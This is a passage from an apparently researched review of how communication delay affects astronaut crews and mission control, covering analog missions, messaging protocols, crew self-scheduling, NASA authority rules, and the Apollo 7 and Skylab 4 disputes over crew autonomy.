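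These ratings come from one crew, and cleaning was the only task done both with and without a delay. Some of the difference in ratings could therefore reflect the tasks themselves, since loading trash and running a science experiment differ in how pleasant they are.

The astronauts thought the experiment was important but too small, and they asked for tasks with more back-and-forth, more complexity and more time pressure. One suggested a delay that lasted all day. Station crews work to a packed schedule, and a single delayed task cannot show how a crew falls further and further behind. Karasinski and colleagues heard similar remarks in interviews with simulation crews, support staff and researchers, who said that the burden builds up over time and that people overestimate how well they will cope with a delay.

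### Undersea missions

NASA has tested communication delays in an underwater habitat off Key West, Florida, where crews in its Extreme Environment Mission Operations (NEEMO) program live for one to three weeks. For half of the 14-day NEEMO 14 mission, the crew worked with a 20-minute one-way delay and only two contacts a day. Rader and colleagues report that crews did more than 340 exploration tasks across the two halves, and that the delay made little detectable difference to how many they finished or how long they took. A crew that knows its work can evidently do planned tasks without live help.

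Emergencies were harder to test. NEEMO 15 was meant to find how long a delay has to be before it does harm, using 12 tasks with delays of up to 20 minutes. Bad weather left time for only two of them, one with no delay and one with a 30-second delay. In *Examination of Communication Delays on Team Performance*, Leveton, Keeton and colleagues (2012) report slight differences in teamwork and performance between the two. But one task was a medical emergency and the other a fire, so the differences may have come from the type of emergency rather than the delay.

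On NEEMO 16 the crew completed all their routine activities at a 50-second delay. They also faced three unfamiliar emergencies, with one-way delays of zero, 5 and 10 minutes. Palinkas and colleagues report that the crew considered a 5-minute delay equivalent to no contact. In the 5-minute scenario, a venomous lionfish had stung a crew member, and the slow exchange with the doctor on shore put the patient's safety at risk. The controllers based their advice on what the crew had been doing when the last message left, so it didn't account for anything they had done since. Advice can be out of date in the same way as commands based on old data, which controllers would avoid sending.

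If a 5-minute delay already feels like no contact, a delay of 10 or 20 minutes may not feel much worse. Tests of science on simulated spacewalks partly support this. *Using Science-Driven Analog Research to Investigate Extravehicular Activity Science Operations Concepts* (Beaton et al., 2019) describes BASALT, a project in which teams did real biological and geological fieldwork under the conditions of a Mars mission. In one BASALT test that Karasinski and colleagues list, participants reported little or no difference between delays of 5 and 10 minutes. In another, scientists on "Earth" made more frantic decisions at 5 minutes than at a longer delay, because at 5 minutes they still hoped to influence the spacewalk before the crew moved on, and at the longer delay they knew they could not.

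In a laboratory study by Armstead and Henning, by contrast, teams sharing out resources did progressively worse as the delay grew. Both results can be right if the tasks differ. A geologist in the field can carry on without advice, but partners who must agree on every step are slowed by each extra minute of delay.

An experiment on NEEMO 21, in July and August 2016, measured in more detail how the time is spent. Li, Crues and colleagues, who describe it in *A Simulation Based Investigation of High Latency Space Systems Operations*, gave the crew a simulated life-support system on a laptop and caused one fault per day, with a one-way communication delay of 15 minutes. When the alarm sounded, the crew reported the fault, mission control sent back a procedure, and the crew carried it out. The table gives the average times for five delayed activities.

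| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| Crew logs the fault and reports it | 5 minutes |
| Messages travel both ways | 36 minutes |
| Mission control prepares the answer, and other delays | 7 minutes |
| Crew receives the answer but has not yet started | 10 minutes |
| Crew carries out the procedure | 10 minutes |
| Total | 69 minutes |

The travel time exceeds 30 minutes because one of the five faults needed two exchanges. The other stages alone took 33 minutes. In the earlier example, a fault had to be fixed within 30 minutes, which left people only 15 minutes to think and act. If the other stages took as long as they did in NEEMO 21, help from Earth would come too late even with Mars at its closest.

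A trained crew facing a real danger would surely not take ten minutes to start work. The NEEMO crew had only minimal training on the simulation, and the faults threatened nobody. On the other hand, Li and colleagues left out two activities with even longer waits, and the person playing mission control had inserted the faults and so did not need to diagnose them. In a real anomaly, diagnosis could take longer than any other step.

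### How a conversation breaks down

Some of the trouble with a delay arises because people in a live conversation take turns and use the order of remarks to match answers to questions. Fischer, Mosier and Orasanu studied conversations between crew and ground in the 2012 habitat simulations and, according to Karasinski and colleagues' summary, found that the delay made people speak at the same time or out of sequence.

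Suppose the one-way delay is five minutes. At 10:00 an astronaut asks whether to close a valve, and at 10:08 asks whether to switch off a pump. At 10:11 the astronaut hears the capcom say, "Yes, go ahead." The answer is about the valve, because the question about the pump will not reach Earth until 10:13. But an astronaut busy with the pump could easily take it as permission to switch the pump off. To avoid the mistake, the astronaut would have to work out when each message was sent while working on the pump.

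In a later laboratory experiment, Fischer and Mosier had teams repair system failures with and without a communication delay. The delayed teams took significantly longer, mainly when they communicated by voice, which is consistent with the 2012 crews' preference for text. But the teams without a delay may have made more incorrect repairs, possibly because waiting gives people time to check an idea before they act on it. This last result is too tentative to rely on.

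Delay also makes it harder to pass information through a large team. Tanaka, DeChurch and Contractor studied this in the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a sealed mock habitat at Johnson Space Center, using a task where people had to route messages to the right person. Four out of five messages arrived when there was no delay, and one out of five arrived when the delay was 180 seconds. In *Organizing for Mars* (2023), Lungeanu, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues found that isolation and delay also affected how long tasks took and how well HERA crews and ground teams performed together.

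Dorothy Carter, who studies teamwork at Michigan State University, attributes such losses to a lack of "collective attention", or several people concentrating on the same problem at the same time. Tekip (2026), in *NASA-backed study reveals key to teamwork under pressure*, describes how participants in Michigan acted as mission control for HERA crews at different delays. The delays disrupted collective attention, which accounted for the weaker performance. The paper on the study, *Collective Attention in Virtual Teams*, also reports that experience with the task reduced the effect. Its advice to keep messages simple and share leadership rests mostly on a computer model of a team, calibrated to the real data, and still needs to be tested with crews.

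Attention helps explain the five-minute mark in the undersea tests. With a delay of a few seconds, crew and ground can still look at the same problem, but after five minutes the crew has usually moved on to the next step. HERA crew members told Karasinski and colleagues that they ignored messages that were out of date or unrelated to their current task, and others described mission control as playing catch-up.

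### Rules for talking across a delay

Much of the confusion is about which message answers which, so people can reduce it by labeling their messages. Mosier and Fischer spent several years developing protocols that help people keep track of the topic and order of messages. For example, an astronaut could start each message with its subject and the time of the message it answers. In the example above, the capcom would have said that the answer was to the 10:00 question about the valve.

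SF State's *Researchers develop NASA protocols for time-delay challenges* describes how the researchers first worked with pairs of students at San Francisco State University, who sat in neighboring offices and pretended to be millions of miles apart. The team then took the protocols to NEEMO and HERA crews. *Meeting the Challenge of Transmission Delay* (Mosier and Fischer, 2023) reports on separate protocols for different media, such as voice and text.

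Crew members trained in the protocols rated their communication with mission control as highly on delayed days as on normal ones, according to Karasinski and colleagues' summary. Untrained crew members rated it much lower on delayed days. Mission control said that crews did some tasks improperly, did not follow the procedures well and needed time-consuming extra help. It also complained that the delay made it harder to assert itself with the crew. The protocols made conversation feel better, but the ratings do not show that the trained crews also did better work.

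Software can do some of the labeling. *Echo* (Schor, 2024) presents a messaging program that shows a progress bar for each message in transit, marks messages that arrive out of sequence and groups messages into threads. Nineteen crew members and controllers used it during three simulated missions at the University of North Dakota. The progress bar seemed to reduce stress and improve performance, but the sequence markers and threads had less effect. This is surprising, since Mosier and Fischer's protocols deal with sequence and threads. Perhaps people waiting for an answer mainly want to know when it can arrive. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from the other features.

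Training, like software, has to serve both crew and ground. The people Karasinski and colleagues interviewed recommended practicing with a delay before the mission and setting expectations for everyone involved, including controllers and families. They also said relationships formed before launch eased problems later. They saw some advantages in a delay, because it reduces distractions and micromanagement and because crews who relied less on mission control grew closer.

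### The controllers' side

Most of these experiments measured the crew's performance. Diamond, Leon and de León (2025), in *Mars Mission Communication Delays and Impact on Mission Controller Performance*, instead studied the controllers during a 21-day simulated mission with a 20-minute one-way delay. All tasks were completed with live communication, but 16.7% were left incomplete with the delay.

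Tasks in which something had gone wrong were left incomplete 33.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for routine tasks. If all three percentages refer to the delayed tasks, the smallest whole numbers that fit them are 24 routine tasks and 6 with a problem, with five unfinished in all. In that case, completing one more problem task would have cut the failure rate for those tasks from a third to a sixth. The controllers also made mistakes on six of their task forms when there was a delay and on one when there was not.

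The problems themselves added more to the controllers' workload than the delay did.

| Average workload score | Live communication | 20-minute delay |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 34.0 | 38.6 |
| Tasks with a problem | 52.8 | 58.7 |

The delay raised the scores by about 5 or 6 points, and a problem raised them by about 19 or 20. The controllers' stress did not change significantly with the delay, but they reported more stress when there was a problem, and the crew did not notice that stress. Controllers may therefore be struggling even when they sound calm, and a crew would have little chance of hearing the strain over a delayed link.

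*Will Communication Delays Impact Mission Controllers?* (Diamond, 2022) covers two 21-day missions at the University of North Dakota, with one-way delays of 10 and 20 minutes. The delay again reduced the number of completed tasks, but Diamond found no evidence across both missions that it worsened mood or raised workload. The increase in workload reported in the 2025 paper is therefore less certain than the drop in completed tasks.

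The losses from delay in the 2012 NASA test and the 2025 study are closer than they first appear, and the experiments differ in several ways that could explain why the 2025 losses were larger.

| | Frank and colleagues | Diamond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One-way delay | 300 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Compared with | 50 seconds | No delay |
| Round trips that fit into two hours | 12 | 3 |
| Setting | Repeated two-hour runs | A 21-day mission |
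| Main measure | Activities the crew finished | Tasks in work by mission controllers |
| Loss | About one activity in 12 | One task in six |

The length of the delay probably matters most. If a task needs two exchanges with Earth, the messages alone take 20 minutes at a 300-second delay and 80 minutes at a 20-minute delay. A crew in the NASA test could still finish such a task within its two hours, but at a 20-minute delay it would have to start almost at once. The NASA test also had no comparison without a delay, so it could not measure what participants had already lost at 50 seconds.

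The type of work also made a difference. The NASA crew could do most of their jobs, such as changing a filter, without hearing from a controller. Controllers can do very little without information from the crew, so a long delay affects them directly. The participants in Houston were also professionals with years of experience in mission control, while the controllers at the university habitat in North Dakota probably had less practice.

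The 2012 study had only five runs in each condition, and the 2025 paper covered only one mission, so neither figure is precise enough to predict how many tasks a Mars crew would fail to finish.

### The delays nobody has tested

Researchers have mostly tested medium-length delays. A 2024 review by Parisi and colleagues analyzed 32 experiments from 22 papers. Of the experiments, 28 used one-way delays of between 30 seconds and 22 minutes, and three used delays of less than two seconds, as in low Earth orbit. Only one fell in the range expected for the new Moon missions, and it studied air traffic control rather than spaceflight. Controllers spoke to people playing the pilots of uncrewed aircraft, and found the exchange less acceptable with a five-second delay than with a one-second delay.

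A year later, Karasinski and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, widened the search to 52 experiments. Fifteen were relevant to spaceflight and designed to measure the effects of delay, and two of those covered lunar delays. Their paper gives the lunar delay as 4 to 12 seconds one way, not round trip.

Research on problem solving has a similar gap, but at long delays. Parisi and colleagues found four papers on solving problems across a Mars-like delay. Fischer and Mosier worked on all four, and each tested a delay of five minutes one way. None tested 22 minutes. NEEMO 21 used a 15-minute delay, but its crew waited for mission control to send the solution. Nobody has yet tested a crew and a ground team working out an unfamiliar fault together when each exchange takes three-quarters of an hour, which is when the ground's expertise would be most valuable and hardest to use.

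Medical tests give some idea of how a delay of a few seconds would affect work on the Moon. On two early NEEMO missions, Rader and colleagues report, surgeons could not operate successfully by remote control when the delay exceeded about one second. But Hurst and colleagues found that an expert could still guide untrained people to take usable ultrasound images with a one-way delay of 2.5 seconds, or a 5-second round trip. They warned that a longer delay could be a problem for complex procedures. NASA's chart of what moves to the crew uses ultrasound with a doctor on Earth as its example for round trips of 5 to 10 seconds, so this result suggests that live guidance still works at the lower end of that range, at least for simple scans.

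*Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing* (Yeam, Bhatt and colleagues, June 2026) describes a randomized experiment in which instructors remotely taught beginners to stitch a wound. With a 4-second delay, the beginners took longer to complete five stitches than without it, but the gap had shrunk by the fifth and the stitches were just as good. The instructors reported a higher workload with the delay, which also burdened the people giving advice in several of the other experiments.

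Suturing in a quiet room is very different from a moonwalk, where a warning about a loose strap may be useless after 12 seconds. Parisi and colleagues planned to have pairs, one person playing an astronaut and the other mission control, work together over a video link with delays of 0 to 10 seconds in two-second steps. HERA was also due to simulate lunar delays. According to Karasinski and colleagues, NASA's flight operations staff regard the lunar delay as a lower priority. Artemis II has since flown around the Moon with such a delay, but its crew spent most of the flight inside a spacecraft, where a few seconds matter less than they would to someone climbing down a ladder.

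## Who plans the day and who has the last word

Controllers have complained that a communication delay makes it harder to assert themselves with a crew, but this is a problem only if the decision should have been theirs. Suppose mission control schedules a filter change for the morning and a camera inspection for the afternoon, and tells the crew to wear heart monitors overnight. Astronauts who can choose the order of their work may inspect the camera first. If they can also change the plan, they may postpone the inspection until next week. If they can refuse a decision made on Earth, they may choose not to wear the monitors.

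Long simulations and trials of planning software give some evidence of how crews use the freedom to arrange and change their work. An experiment in which crews refuse mission control's instructions would be hard to run, so the evidence on refusals comes mainly from regulations and two flights, Apollo 7 and Skylab 4.

### Freedom and mood

*High versus low crewmember autonomy in space simulation environments* (Kanas, Saylor and colleagues, 2010) compared simulated missions with high and low crew autonomy. In this line of research, high autonomy meant that the crew heard from mission control rarely and after a delay, and low autonomy meant frequent contact in real time. *High versus low crewmember autonomy during a 105-day Mars simulation mission* (Kanas, Harris and colleagues, 2011) made the same comparison with a crew of six who lived in sealed modules in Moscow in 2009. The autonomous phase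 was the last 35 days (Gushin, Shved and colleagues, 2012, *Some psychophysiological and behavioral aspects of adaptation to simulated autonomous Mission*).

Karasinski and colleagues report that crew members rated their mood, self-direction and freedom to plan their work higher when autonomy was high. But the delay began at the same time as the extra freedom, so it is unclear how much each contributed. By then the crew also had 70 days of practice and were nearing the end of the mission, and either could have improved their mood. It would be cleaner to test freedom and delay separately, in different crews, and to vary the order of the phases.

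Crews at the Hawaii Space Exploration Analog and Simulation (HI-SEAS), a NASA-funded simulated Mars habitat, have had much more freedom. HI-SEAS's *Mission Operational Autonomy* describes near-full crew autonomy with a 20-minute communication delay, and contrasts it with the low autonomy of space station crews. Heinicke, Dunn and colleagues (2017) explain in *Evolution of Crew Work Routines in Autonomous, Long-Duration Mars Simulation Missions* that the volunteers typically organize their own schedule around assigned research and habitat upkeep. Three crews of six completed missions of 4, 8 and 12 months there, the last ending in 2016, according to *Crew self-organization and group-living habits* (Heinicke, Poulet and colleagues, 2021).

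All three crews planned for themselves, so these missions show that a small group can run its own days for a year, but not whether it does so better than a group with a timetable from Earth. A real Mars crew would also move from Earth's timetable to its own as the communication delay grew from seconds to minutes. HI-SEAS planned to study that transition during an eight-month mission, and considers mission control's role in it crucial.

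NASA's year-long Mars simulation, the Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog (CHAPEA), has now run twice. For the second mission, four people lived in a 1,700-square-foot habitat in Houston for 378 days, from October 19, 2025 to October 31, 2026, according to *Astronauts Just Finished a Year-Long Mars Habitat Simulation* (Kluger, 2026). The mission ended too recently to settle how much freedom suits a crew, but its commander, Ross Elder, described a source of delay that most delay experiments leave out. Large files take time to send as well as time to travel, which gives a crew a reason to say less. Elder said that a single thumbs-up emoji, at about four megabytes, would hold a message up by another four minutes.

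### When crews call less

Crews say less as a mission goes on. In SIRIUS-19, a simulated Moon mission in Moscow, three women and three men spent 120 days in the chambers that had housed the Mars-500 crew. Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues (2021) counted the crew's messages for *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions*. The crew could phone mission control live for the first and last ten days. In between, every message took five minutes to arrive, in either direction.

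| Contact from the crew | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Live phone calls in ten days | 320 | 34 |
| Total length of those calls | 11 hours | 1 hour 17 minutes |
| Video messages in a week | 200 | 115 to 120 |

The calls became less frequent but still lasted about two minutes each. The delay cannot have directly caused the drop, since there was no delay during the last ten days. By then the crew had either learned to manage on their own or lost the habit of asking.

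The crew also mentioned fewer problems and made fewer requests in its messages. Supolkina and colleagues see this partly as a sign of successful adaptation, because the crew had mastered its equipment and needed less advice. They also see signs of "detachment", in which an isolated crew resists mission control's recommendations and relies increasingly on its own knowledge, values and priorities. They had seen this in Mars-500, where the crew told the ground less about its problems and made more decisions by itself. Controllers sometimes knew too little to give practical advice, and both sides began to act on assumptions about each other.

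From Earth, a crew with few problems looks the same as a crew that doesn't report its problems. Researchers could tell the two apart by comparing the crew's messages with a log of what went wrong, but not by counting messages alone. The SIRIUS crew had more routine work and less maintenance than a real crew would, so they may have had less to report. Contact rose again during the simulated landing in both missions, which suggests that the crews still talked to mission control when they had something to discuss.

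More contact can also bring more friction. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) followed the six men of Mars-500, from Russia, Europe and China, who were confined from June 2010 to November 2011. Each man reported weekly whether he had had a conflict with a crewmate or with mission control. In total, they reported 41 conflicts with mission control and 8 with each other. Conflicts with mission control peaked in the 30 days around the simulated Mars landing, and the men reported about half as many after the landing as before it.

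Basner and colleagues suggest that greater crew autonomy might reduce such conflicts, but Mars-500 had no second crew with a different arrangement, so the idea remains a guess. The figures are also weaker than the ratio of five to one implies. Two of the men made 85% of the reports, and a quarrel that lasted three weeks could count three times. It is also easier to admit to a quarrel with mission control than with a crewmate one lives with. The 41 reports came from 444 weekly questionnaires, so more than 90% of the questionnaires had no report of conflict with mission control.

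Monotony may have been the bigger burden. The crew rated their workload at 43 out of 100 in the first quarter of the mission and between 30 and 34 after that. *During the Long Way to Mars*, whose first author was a member of the crew, describes two or three months of enthusiasm, then a low period, then better spirits as the landing approached, and more monotony after it. Letting the crew rearrange the day would not have relieved the monotony, because the days contained little that was new.

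### Letting the crew write the schedule

NASA has tested a limited form of crew autonomy with Playbook, a browser-based planning program. Planners on Earth normally write a station crew's timetable, but with Playbook an astronaut drags activities from a list onto a personal timeline. Marquez's *Promoting Astronaut Autonomy in Human Spaceflight Missions* lists the benefits NASA hopes for. Astronauts can use what they know about how long work really takes, and they need not sit idle while they wait for an answer. The risks are that astronauts are not expert planners, that planning could overload them, and that their schedules might break the rules that keep a spacecraft running.

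Schedules are hard to write because activities constrain each other. Two astronauts may need the same camera, one experiment may have to follow another, and a noisy job may have to wait until a crewmate has finished a recording. In a laboratory study, Marquez's team measured how people with no planning experience handled such constraints. The more activities had constraints, the harder the participants had to work and the less efficient and effective they were. When a constraint linked two or more activities, they were also less aware of the state of their plan. The difficulty also varied with the type of constraint.

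These results come from novices in a laboratory, so they suggest where astronauts would go wrong but not how often. They fit what happened on the space station, where an astronaut used Playbook in five exercises, each allowing more freedom than the last. In the first, the astronaut planned an imaginary day for practice, and in the second, the astronaut followed a plan that others had prepared. In the third, the astronaut planned part of an afternoon. In the last two, the astronaut wrote a schedule and carried it out two days later, the first time anyone had done so in space. The program was easy to start using, but it did not display the station's complicated constraints clearly enough.

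The trial also created significant extra work for ground controllers, presumably because they had to check the astronaut's plan against everything else happening on the station. If so, the astronaut could choose the schedule but still depended on Earth to check it. A Mars crew could also send its plan to Earth for checking, which would bring back much of the delay it was trying to avoid, or it could use software to check the plan on board.

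Playbook now has two aids of that kind. One shades the parts of the timeline where an activity must not go, and the other proposes a correction when a plan breaks a rule. In early 2025, Marquez's team was still measuring how much they help.

The longer trials took place in HERA, the mock habitat at Johnson Space Center. In its sixth series of missions, four crews of four spent 45 days each inside. They had to plan four of those days themselves and could plan more if they wished. Marquez (2025), in *Crew Autonomy Through Self-Scheduling*, reports that they scheduled one in four of the flexible activities, and takes this as a sign that they adopted the method without prompting. But they left the rest to others, perhaps because the existing plan suited them or because moving an activity was more trouble than it was worth. In the seventh series, crews had to plan eight days, nearly 20% of the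 mission.

Even then, the crew could choose only when to do the work, because the list of activities still came from the ground. Playbook therefore tests a crew's freedom to choose the order of its activities and, in a limited way, to change a plan, but not whether a crew should be able to drop an activity that mission control wants.

### The written rules

The formal rules on who may overrule whom are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Space Flight*, and they differ between the space station and other NASA missions.

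Under the space station crew's code of conduct, the commander should carry out the mission as the flight director directs. The commander may change the daily routine without asking only to deal with contingencies, do urgent work that protects the crew or the station, or carry out critical flight operations. The commander may use "any reasonable and necessary means" to do the job, but only in ways consistent with the flight director's authority, and the flight director decides any matter outside the commander's authority.

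The code leaves the detailed division of roles to the flight rules. An astronaut who willfully breaks the code could face a fine or up to a year in prison.

On other NASA missions, which would include a NASA flight to Mars, a rule gives the commander "absolute authority" to do whatever the commander judges necessary to keep order, keep everyone on board safe, and protect the spacecraft. This includes using physical force. In normal flight, however, the commander answers to the flight director.

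| Freedom | Space station | Other NASA missions |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the order of work | Only where the ground's plan leaves it open | No specific rule; the commander answers to the flight director in normal flight |
| Change the plan | For contingencies, urgent safety work and critical operations | When the commander judges it necessary for order, safety or the spacecraft |
| Refuse a decision from Earth | No general right | The commander can take any action necessary for safety |

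Astronauts on the station have one clear right of refusal. Those who volunteer as subjects in medical research can withdraw without giving a reason, and nobody may punish them for it. In the example at the start of this section, a crew member could refuse to wear the heart monitor if it were part of an experiment, but probably not if the flight surgeon had ordered it for safety.

The rule for other missions separates normal flight from emergencies but does not establish who decides which of the two a crew is in. Houston can decide quickly today, but near Mars, at a distance of 20 light-minutes, the commander would have to decide first and explain later. The rule also allows only NASA's administrator, or someone the administrator designates, to decide that a commander is no longer fit to command. Nobody on Earth could make that decision during a two-week blackout, so NASA would have to give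 the power to someone on board before launch.

### Apollo 7

Apollo 7, the first crewed Apollo flight, is the best-known case of a crew refusing instructions. Wally Schirra, Donn Eisele and Walter Cunningham spent almost 11 days in Earth orbit in October 1968, and all three caught colds. Today's regulations were written much later, but the flight is a good test of them because Schirra clashed with mission control over three quite different decisions.

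The first dispute came before launch. A flight rule barred launching in strong winds, because they could have blown the capsule back over land after an abort, and its seats might not have protected the crew in a hard landing. Managers decided to waive the rule. Smithsonian Magazine (2018) reports that Schirra, the commander, fought the decision and finally gave way "with great concern". The dispute is a poor example of an unruly crew, because Schirra was defending the flight rules.

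In orbit, Schirra refused to make a television broadcast as planned. Discover's *Apollo 7* quotes him as saying, "I refuse to foul up our time lines this way." He had changed the plan but not rejected the task, and the crew made its broadcasts later and received a special Emmy for them, according to NASA. Under today's rules for non-station missions, the commander answers to the flight director in normal flight, so such a change would be hard to justify unless the broadcast really threatened the safety of the flight.

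The serious quarrel began about halfway through the flight, when the crew suggested coming home with their suits on and their helmets off. Cabin pressure would rise during the descent, and they wanted to pinch their noses and blow to clear their ears. The new helmets had no opening at the front, and the astronauts feared that their eardrums might burst. Flight surgeons and managers debated the idea for the rest of the mission. Deke Slayton, who was responsible for the astronauts, tried from mission control to persuade them to wear the helmets, but Schirra was adamant, NASA reports. They landed without helmets and were unharmed.

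The good outcome does not prove that Schirra was right, because a helmet protects an astronaut if the cabin loses pressure, and one descent in which the cabin held its pressure is little evidence about that risk. The crew knew how their ears felt and the engineers knew more about how a cabin could fail, so neither side had all the information needed to weigh a likely injury against an unlikely death. Under today's rules, a commander could claim authority over the helmets as a safety matter, and a flight director could reply that a head cold is not an emergency.

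Communication delay would have made little difference to this dispute, because the two sides had days to exchange arguments. Many disagreements between a Mars crew and Earth would also leave time for discussion, and the question would be whose judgment should prevail.

Mission control had no way to enforce its decision in orbit, and any penalties came afterwards. According to Astronomy's *Apollo 7*, none of the three flew again, and they waited 40 years for the medals that every other Apollo crew received at once. *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's history of the program, records that Schirra had announced before the launch that this would be his last flight, so the threat of not flying again could not have had much effect on him. Niiler quotes the Smithsonian curator Teasel Muir-Harmony, who thinks that having "very little at stake" may help explain the behavior. The threat of losing a future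 flight might also be weaker for astronauts two years from home.

### The Skylab "strike"

The third and last crew of Skylab, NASA's first space station, supposedly went on strike. In the usual version, Jerry Carr, Ed Gibson and Bill Pogue switched off the radio one day in December 1973 and did as they pleased. NASA's *The Real Story of the Skylab 4 "Strike" in Space* traces the story to the journalist Henry Cooper, who wrote in 1976 of "a sort of sitdown strike". A 1980 Harvard Business School case study added the claim that the crew switched off the radio, and dated the strike to December 27. Neither account gave a source for the strike, and the astronauts were not interviewed for either.

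The transcripts for that day show the crew doing medical tests, observing the Sun for seven and a half hours, photographing the Earth and sending down three television broadcasts. The crew had the previous day off, as scheduled, to rest after a spacewalk of about seven hours, but Gibson spent part of it making extra solar observations.

NASA suggests that the story of the silent radio may be a garbled memory of December 25, when the station was out of range of every ground antenna for a whole orbit, about 90 minutes. Gibson gave the National Space Society a different explanation. He said the astronauts took turns listening for calls so that the other two could work undisturbed, and once all three had their radios off for an orbit by mistake. Astronomy's *Was there really a "mutiny" aboard the Skylab space station* also reports that mistake and Gibson's denial that there was any strike. In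 neither account did the crew refuse to talk.

NASA has an interest in denying a mutiny, so its conclusion needs other evidence. The transcripts, which NASA published soon after the flight, offer some support, and newspapers of the time did not mention a strike. *The Last Mission*, a chapter of NASA's official history of Skylab, also attributes the crew's six weeks of overwork largely to the agency's own planners. They wanted the new crew to match the pace the previous crew had reached by the end of its mission, and gave the new crew almost no time to adjust to weightlessness.

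Robert Parker, one of the program's scientists, had promised researchers about 30 hours of experiment work a day from the three men combined. Every attempt to go above about 25 failed, and around the end of the first month Parker cut the plan by about 15%, to roughly 25.5 hours. Gibson complained of a "33-day fire drill" and resolved to take as long as each job needed, even if that left some work undone at the end of the day. This decision about the pace of work was the closest anyone came to refusing an order.

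The crew could have complained sooner over their live radio link, but the public could listen to it, and they did not want to read about their mistakes in the newspapers. They recorded their complaints on an onboard tape instead, and mission control read the transcripts nearly a day later. This in effect created a longer delay than a Mars crew would face, except during a communications blackout. The controllers were not frank either. Parker recalled that nobody who spoke to the crew ever suggested they were doing less than a great job.

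An incident on the first day had made Carr more cautious. Pogue had vomited, and Gibson feared that the doctors would overreact, so he and Carr agreed to report only nausea and throw the evidence away. They had forgotten that a recorder was running. Houston read the transcript the next day, and Alan Shepard, the head of the astronaut office, reprimanded them over the open radio. Carr called it "a dumb decision". The episode shows why a crew might hold things back, and why the crew's own reports may not be enough for mission control.

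At the end of December, Carr asked for "straight words" about how the crew was doing. Mission control sent up a long written assessment, and on December 30 the crew and mission control discussed it in less than an hour. The crew learned that they had done about as much between days 15 and 30 of their mission as the previous crew had in the same period. They got some protected time before bed, although planners could still interrupt it for a rare scientific opportunity. Carr also proposed that the crew do non-urgent work whenever it suited them, the kind of freedom Playbook offers today.

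Two days later a flight director noticed that the astronauts were planning in advance and staying ahead of schedule. By the end of their 84 days they had done more science than planned. Practice must have helped, and so must the lighter workload, since Parker had cut the plan weeks before the conversation. But the dispute ended when the crew gained some say over their day, which didn't require defying anyone.

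### What mission control veterans recommend

For *Leading Autonomous Component Teams in Multiteam Systems*, Bauer, Carter and Landon interviewed 31 current and former members of NASA's mission control, including flight directors, flight controllers and capcoms, about how the work would have to change for Mars. In about an hour, each person described a real problem that several teams had solved together and then considered how they would solve it on a long, distant mission.

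Many, if not all, agreed that the crew would need more autonomy, but they disagreed about how to provide it. About half recommended measures that still leave the crew relying on others, such as more automation on board and clear, complete packages of instructions from Earth. The rest wanted to rely more on the crew, with mission control handing over more decisions, building trust before launch and training both sides longer. Nearly half mentioned training, usually as an alternative to automation, because they doubted that software would cope with unexpected failures.

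One interviewee described a way to divide the work between the crew and mission control. If a system failed, the crew would shut it down and switch to a backup, and would have the last word on making the ship safe. Mission control would then work out a recovery plan, send it all at once and wait to hear how it went. This arrangement would have suited the 2013 cooling failure.

Another interviewee worried about losing the conversation between mission control and the crew. Today mission control tells the crew what it is thinking, asks what they can see, and decides with them. With a long delay, the ground could make a plan without learning what the crew knows about the situation, or the crew could make one without learning what the ground knows.

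All 31 participants came from mission control, so the study shows how much authority controllers are willing to give up, not how much astronauts want. It is striking that so many accepted the need for a change that would shrink their own role. But supporting autonomy in general is easy in an interview, and the test would be whether that support holds when the crew and the flight director disagree on a specific decision.

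### The case for the crew

The best argument for crew authority is that the crew knows things mission control does not. Astronauts know what their ship "looks and smells and feels like", as one interviewee put it. Mission control also receives less data from a ship as it travels farther away. Another interviewee pointed out that a small capsule near the Moon, with less power and smaller antennas, can send far less data than a large station in low orbit. On Skylab, the crew knew that a job took two or three times as long as the plan allowed, but the planners took weeks to accept it.

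Crews also save time when they can decide for themselves. At Mars, asking mission control to approve a swap of two activities and waiting for a reply could take 45 minutes.

Morale is a weaker argument for autonomy than it first appears. Crews in simulations report better moods with more freedom, but the size of the benefit is unknown because the effect of freedom can't be separated from the effects of communication delay and time in the mission. Interviews by Karasinski and colleagues also suggest a drawback. Crew members who had lived with a delay welcomed the independence, but some felt severely lonely and missed hearing voices from home. Crews could make more decisions themselves without having less contact with Earth, although in most simulations more freedom has come with less contact.

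### The case for Earth

Tired people make poor decisions and may not notice that they are tired. One man in Mars-500 developed insomnia that worsened during the mission. He slept about six and a half hours a day on average and accounted for 64% of the crew's missed responses on a weekly attention test. Another man drifted onto a day of nearly 25 hours, and a third split his sleep with long naps. For a fifth of the mission, one of these last two men was asleep while the rest of the crew was awake, or awake while the rest slept. Basner and colleagues warn that such lapses could be dangerous during a docking or an emergency. These problems arose even though the crew's timetable followed the 24-hour clock. Mission control can spot such a pattern from outside but cannot necessarily prevent it.

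Isolation can also lead a crew into groupthink, the tendency to seek agreement rather than consider other options. In SIRIUS-19, the six crew members came to see one another as more alike over the months, and their ways of communicating converged. That probably made it easier for them to live together, but it could also leave nobody on board to question a bad idea. An outsider who does not have to live with the crew is well placed to do so.

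A small crew also cannot match mission control's expertise, and its skills fade without practice. *The Last Mission* recounts that at the end of Skylab 4, the crew opened four circuit breakers by mistake and disabled some of the thrusters that turned their capsule. On the way down, Carr found that the controls did not respond and switched to a backup within seconds. The incident is an argument for regular practice during long flights and for crews that can act without waiting for advice.

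The most serious objection is that crew independence can damage the information both sides depend on. When a crew reports less, mission control's picture of the ship becomes less accurate and its advice gets worse. The crew then has good reason to ignore the advice and report even less. This cycle is hard for the people involved to notice, because the crew's decisions may turn out well for months before the crew needs help from people who no longer know how the ship is set up.

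This objection applies to some freedoms more than others. Little is lost if a crew swaps two routine tasks without telling mission control, but if it reroutes the cooling system without saying so, controllers may send instructions for a configuration that no longer exists. The station's commander already has a duty to inform the flight director fully, accurately and in good time about the state of the station. The rule that would govern a flight to Mars gives the commander much wider powers but does not include that duty.

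## Onboard software that diagnoses and advises

A crew near Mars could have full authority to deal with a dangerous fault and still not know what was wrong. On the space station, mission control in Houston would diagnose it. NASA wants onboard software to do some of that diagnosis, at least until mission control can reply.

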